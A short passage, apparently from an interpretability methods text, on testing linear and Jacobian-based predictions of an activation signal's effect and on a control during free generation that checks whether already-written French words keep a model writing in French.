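Very small signals mainly test whether the Jacobian is correct. The signal sizes and distances at which each prediction fails are more informative. If the first two predictions fail but the Jacobian product succeeds, the long-run averages are too coarse for that text. If all three fail only at the signal size used in practice, that signal is too large for a linear prediction.

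Free generation needs one more control. At a chosen step, the researcher subtracts the difference between the two states, as measured under the recorded text. This removes the remaining signal but leaves the words already generated in place. If the model still writes in French, those words are sustaining it.
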